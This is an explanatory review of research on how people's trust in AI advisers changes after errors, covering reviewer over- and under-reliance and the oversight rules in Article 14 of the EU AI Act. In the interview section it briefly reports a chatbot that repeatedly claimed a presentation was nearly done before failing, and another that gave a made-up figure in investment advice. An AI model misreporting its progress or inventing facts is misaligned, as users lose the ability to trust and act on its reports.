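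Testing the whole hypothesis requires both measuring the schema and comparing a machine with a person, and few experiments have done both. Alarcon summarises research that did, using human and robot partners. The partners let participants down by lacking ability, integrity (keeping to principles the participant shares) or benevolence (having the participant's interests in mind). Perceived trustworthiness fell more for robots than for people, but only after some kinds of violation. Failures of ability had much stronger effects than failures of integrity or benevolence.

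The schema predicted how participants' ratings of benevolence changed after a violation. This is surprising, because a belief that machines hardly ever make mistakes should mainly affect how people judge a machine's ability. Perhaps people who expect flawless performance take a failure personally, or perhaps the questionnaire measures a broader attitude to machines than its name suggests.

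## Tests with AI systems and what they mean for human oversight, 2022 to 2026

The soldier-detection experiments compared a simple detector with a fellow student. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) instead reports three online experiments in which participants worked with an AI, a conventional decision support system that followed a fixed algorithm, or an experienced colleague. The researchers expected the perfect automation schema to hold, and to be stronger for the AI than for the conventional system, because people might see a machine that keeps learning as more of an expert.

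In the first experiment, participants made decisions about loan applications. In the second, they estimated how much of a simulated X-ray was bright enough to be possibly malignant, and in the third, the share of reactive particles in containers at a chemical plant. The researchers told all participants that their adviser was more than 90% reliable. Each participant then made ten decisions with the adviser's recommendation in view. Half the participants received ten correct recommendations. For the other half, the seventh was obviously wrong, such as a full loan for someone with no job and a lot of debt.

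Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the adviser from 0 to 100:

| | Human expert | AI | Conventional system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.73 | 76.35 | 78.31 |
| X-rays | 82.60 | 65.74 | 69.57 |
| Chemical plant | 78.75 | 66.75 | 67.13 |

Participants trusted the human more than the machines in every experiment. An error lowered trust in the X-ray and chemical plant experiments, and perhaps in the loan experiment (77.71 with an error, 81.48 without, p = .053), but participants didn't forgive the human more readily than the machines. Rieger and colleagues called this an *imperfect automation schema*, meaning that people trust a human expert more than a machine from the start and still do after an error.

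The finding of equal forgiveness is less certain than the ranking. Each person rated trust only once, so the "fall" in trust is a difference between groups of about 45 people, and a modest difference in forgiveness could easily go undetected. The researchers also excluded 77 people who had followed the obviously wrong advice exactly, because they couldn't tell whether these people were inattentive or too trusting. This may have removed some of the most trusting participants, but only from the groups that saw an error.

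Loan participants preferred both the AI and the conventional system to the human when asked whether they would want such an adviser to be the only judge of their own application. On a seven-point scale, they rated the conventional system 3.93, the AI 3.68 and the human 2.79.

### What the human's expertise explains

In a 2024 follow-up with the X-ray task, Rieger and colleagues compared an AI with a human expert and a human novice. Each adviser was perfect at first, then made errors, then was perfect again. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least. Their trust fell after the errors and recovered later, and again they forgave all three advisers equally.

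This ranking removes much of the conflict with the older results. Whether people expect more of a machine or of a person seems to depend on which person they have in mind, since a machine can rank above a novice but below an expert. Dzindolet's students compared the detector with somebody much like themselves. Madhavan and Wiegmann's participants also trusted an expert person more than an expert machine.

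Expertise doesn't explain the equal forgiveness, though. If trust falls because an adviser does worse than people expected, the expert should have lost the most trust and the novice the least. Participants forgave all three advisers equally despite rating their reliability differently, which is evidence against the proposed mechanism for people as well as for machines.

It doesn't explain algorithm aversion either. But Dietvorst's participants chose whose forecasts would decide their pay, while Rieger's rated their trust. People might lower their ratings of a machine and a person equally on a questionnaire and still stop using the machine sooner, as the luggage and pump experiments suggested.

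In the loan experiment, participants thought the three advisers were about equally reliable but trusted the human more, so expected accuracy alone can't explain the difference. They also believed that the human took more responsibility for the advice (5.08 out of 7, compared with 3.66 for the AI). That may be why they trusted the human more, but the researchers didn't test the connection.

Participants also underestimated how reliable their advisers were. Their average estimate was about 85% for loans, 77% for X-rays and 75% for the chemical plant, when the true figure was 90% or 100%. Some of this is reasonable caution. Someone who ignored the advertised figure and began by treating every level of reliability as equally likely would estimate 92% after ten correct answers, and 83% after nine correct answers and one error. The loan estimates (86% and 83%) are not far from these figures. The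 X-ray and chemical plant estimates are too low for this explanation, but participants got no feedback on their ten decisions, so if they misjudged the bright area of an X-ray themselves, a correct recommendation would have looked like a mistake.

### Which errors cost an AI the most

Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, asked 33 people to act as safety auditors. They watched image sequences of people near railway tracks, in which a simulated AI had highlighted everyone it detected, and rated its performance from 0 to 100. Perfect detection scored 95.0 on average, missing someone who was hard to see scored 66.2, and missing someone in plain sight scored 53.9. Missing even a hard-to-see person therefore lowered the average rating by about 29 points, and missing someone in plain sight lowered it by about 12 more.

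Danger had the largest effect on the ratings. The average was 36.3 when the AI missed a hard-to-see person on the tracks close to the train, and 81.9 when the person was far away and off the tracks. Müller had told participants that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess danger. The ratings are therefore wrong as a measure of how well the AI detects people, but they are a sensible guide to whether it should drive a train.

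Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, give a different explanation for why easy errors reduce trust. They argue that people judge an AI by what is hard for humans, a habit they call human projection. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot. ChatGPT got 82% right and people got 67%, but the problems people found hard were no harder than the others for ChatGPT.

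Other participants then predicted how ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, would do on a problem. For each additional percentage point of people who had failed the problem, the predicted chance of success fell by 0.65 points for a person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. Participants revised their predictions after seeing one result on a different problem. A failure lowered their predictions more if that problem was easy for humans, and a success raised them more if it was hard.

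Human projection and the perfect automation schema both predict that people will react harshly when a machine gets something obvious wrong. According to the schema, this is because people hold machines to a higher standard than other people. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, people judge the machine as they would a person, assuming that if it fails at easy sums it must be hopeless at difficult ones. The two accounts differ on hard problems, where someone who expects near-perfection should still be surprised by an error. Participants expected ChatGPT to fail more often on hard problems than on easy ones, which favours human projection.

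The same researchers tested real engagement with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions. About 900 current or expecting parents saw conversations in which it had given a useless answer. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, for example, the answer might be close to the subject (where to install one) or far from it (advice on baby food). Parents had rated both kinds as equally useless, yet trust fell 75% more after the answers that were further off, and fewer participants asked for a link to the chatbot (39% compared with 49%).

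The most recent experiment found a much weaker effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams didn't reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones (average bids of 23 and 25 cents, p = .16).

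This result doesn't rule out harm from easy errors. The estimated difference was about one cent, with a standard error of about one cent, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the effect of two extra errors. Easy errors also lowered participants' general expectations of AI more than hard errors did, even though bids hardly changed. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched content about AI did bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. Perhaps the others had already heard that chatbots can pass difficult exams but miscount the letters in a word. Anthis and colleagues also suggest that people may tolerate strange errors if the pattern is easy to learn, as it was here.

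### People who keep using AI after it fails

Interviews with regular users are even harder to reconcile with the idea that one error destroys trust. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025. One business owner asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself but kept using the chatbot, because she felt it had done so much for her in other parts of her life.

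A medical student who had received a made-up figure in investment advice was just as relaxed. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said.

Beacock and colleagues go a little far in concluding that trust frameworks from the 1980s, including Muir's, may no longer explain how people use conversational AI. They recruited only daily users, so their sample excluded anyone who had given up on chatbots after a bad error. The student's remark even fits the older theory, since a person who expects errors has no high expectation for an error to violate. But the interviews show that people can rely on a machine they don't trust if it is useful enough. The original framework, in which users compare the machine's accuracy with their own, does not easily explain this.

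### Approving and rejecting an AI's output

Many jobs now involve approving or rejecting what an AI produces. A loan officer who reviews an AI's recommendations has to find its errors one at a time and approve everything else, whereas the students with the cafeteria coupons decided just once whether to use the machine.

A long run without a visible error can lead the officer to stop checking. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on Mosier and Skitka to argue that this makes more capable systems harder to supervise. The run is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An AI that errs in one case out of 20 has about an 8% chance of getting 50 in a row right. If the AI errs in one case out of ten but the officer notices only half of its errors, she is just as likely to see no errors in 50 cases.

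If a reviewer becomes suspicious of everything the AI produces after it makes a conspicuous mistake, she rejects more of its output but doesn't get better at telling good outputs from bad ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and before the mistake she rejects 40% of the wrong ones and 2% of the sound ones. She catches 20 errors and turns down 19 good recommendations. If she now rejects 80% of the wrong ones and is no better at telling them apart, signal detection theory implies that she will also reject about 17% of the sound ones. She catches 20 more errors but turns down about 140 more good recommendations. That would be worthwhile if the AI were helping to run a train, but probably not if it were assessing loans.

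A human overseer may also distrust the AI on the wrong problems. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants repeatedly assigned mathematics problems to an AI or to people. People answered 78% of the easy problems correctly and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI answered 66% correctly in both sets. Someone who sees the AI fail at an easy problem and takes over the hard ones will do far worse than the AI would have. Participants in Madhavan's 2006 experiment made a similar mistake when they overruled an aid on difficult trials because it had failed on easy ones.

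An error on an easy case can still be a useful guide to how reliable the AI is on other cases. If it got a simple loan wrong because it was using last year's income data, its other recommendations are suspect too. The loan officer needs to know why it failed, or at least how it performs on each kind of case.

PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a study in which people sometimes accepted wrong advice from an AI and sometimes overrode correct advice. The AI scored higher alone than people did with its help.

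### Stated error rates

The simplest remedy is to tell the reviewer how often the AI is wrong. Rieger's participants were all told that their adviser was more than 90% reliable, but their estimates of its reliability still averaged between 75% and 85%, so people don't just adopt the figure they are given. Anthis and colleagues showed participants a summary of the tool's errors before they bid. A bidder who assumed a constant success rate and wanted to maximise expected winnings would have bid about 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids fell by six cents. Having to write their own prompts gave participants another reason to bid low, but their bids still responded only weakly to a large difference in the error rate.

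A single accuracy figure can also mislead people who do believe it. Across Dreyfuss and Raux's two sets of problems, the AI was right 66% of the time and people about 51%. Anyone who knew only these totals would give every problem to the AI and get about 13 out of 20 right. Giving the AI only the hard problems and leaving the rest to people would get about 14 right. Separate error rates for different kinds of case would be more useful, if the reviewer can tell which kind she is looking at.

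### Feedback on results

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested how people learn from feedback after every decision. Their 240 participants worked on three tasks with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time when finding grammatical errors, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. After each of the ten trials in a task, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

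The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule. To measure how firmly each participant held the initial belief, they first asked what the participant would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Participants then moved their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. If someone believes the AI is right 80% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen ten answers, one error should lower her estimate to about 73%, but moving half as far would lower it only to about 76%.

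This result is the opposite of a collapse, and it suggests that people who get steady feedback learn slowly more often than they panic. However, it pools correct and incorrect answers, so it could hide a stronger reaction to errors.

Beliefs about the AI's accuracy also carried over between tasks. A participant whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate about three points higher, even though the AI's accuracy at grammar did not predict its accuracy at planning trips. A reviewer who handles several kinds of output would therefore need separate feedback on each.

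Even plenty of feedback may not teach people when to rely on an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants made 60 choices and learned after each one whether the person or AI they had picked was right. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, only 55% ended up using it for just the hard problems, which was the best strategy. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", 73% did. Making an AI look less human is a simple remedy, though this evidence comes from only 117 people.

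Feedback at work is also often one-sided. A bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. A loan officer who wrongly rejects the AI's recommendation to lend will therefore not discover the mistake unless someone re-examines a sample of her rejections.

### Training that includes failures

Training could show reviewers the AI's errors before their decisions have consequences. In the 2024 experiment by Rieger and colleagues, trust recovered once the adviser was perfect again, so a trainee who sees a failure followed by many successes may start work with a steadier opinion of the AI. The diagram experiment included something like this training, since participants watched ten attempts, including failures, before they bid. They took some account of the failures, but no group saw only successes, so the experiment can't show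 whether the demonstration improved anyone's judgement.

If half the examples in a course are failures but the real rate is one in 50, trainees may learn to reject too much. A verbal warning is probably too weak, because Skitka's students knew that their monitor could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Explaining the errors can also lead to too much trust. In Dzindolet's 2003 studies, an explanation increased reliance on the detector even when that reliance was unwarranted.

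An employer could also plant known errors among the outputs and count how many the reviewer catches. The employer should also count the correct outputs she rejects, because otherwise she could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act already mentions one half of this problem, the possible tendency to follow a system's output automatically or too readily, which it calls automation bias. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems for education or asylum decisions, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, those people must be able to keep this tendency in mind, understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system.

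None of this applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, and 2 August 2028 for AI systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations.

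Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, although algorithm aversion can also distort oversight. They found no explanation for this choice in the Act's legislative history. They also see a mismatch in responsibility, because the supplier must make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system, where the supplier does not control workload or training.

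Article 14 doesn't mention disuse, though it arguably covers it indirectly, because a reviewer who properly understands a system's capacities should be less likely to reject its sound outputs. The article's stated aim of reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights would also extend to a doctor who dismisses a correct warning about a tumour. But the article lets reviewers override a system without requiring them to notice when they do so too often. Lawmakers may have accepted this because a reviewer who approves everything provides no oversight, while one who rejects too much at least leaves the decision with a person.

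Still, warning reviewers only about over-reliance could, like the conspicuous error in the loan example, make them more suspicious without making them better at telling correct outputs from errors. The technical standards that will help companies comply are late, and the EU gave that delay as one reason for amending the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. Standards that did so could require any test of human oversight to report both the share of the AI's errors that reviewers catch and the share of its correct outputs that they reject.
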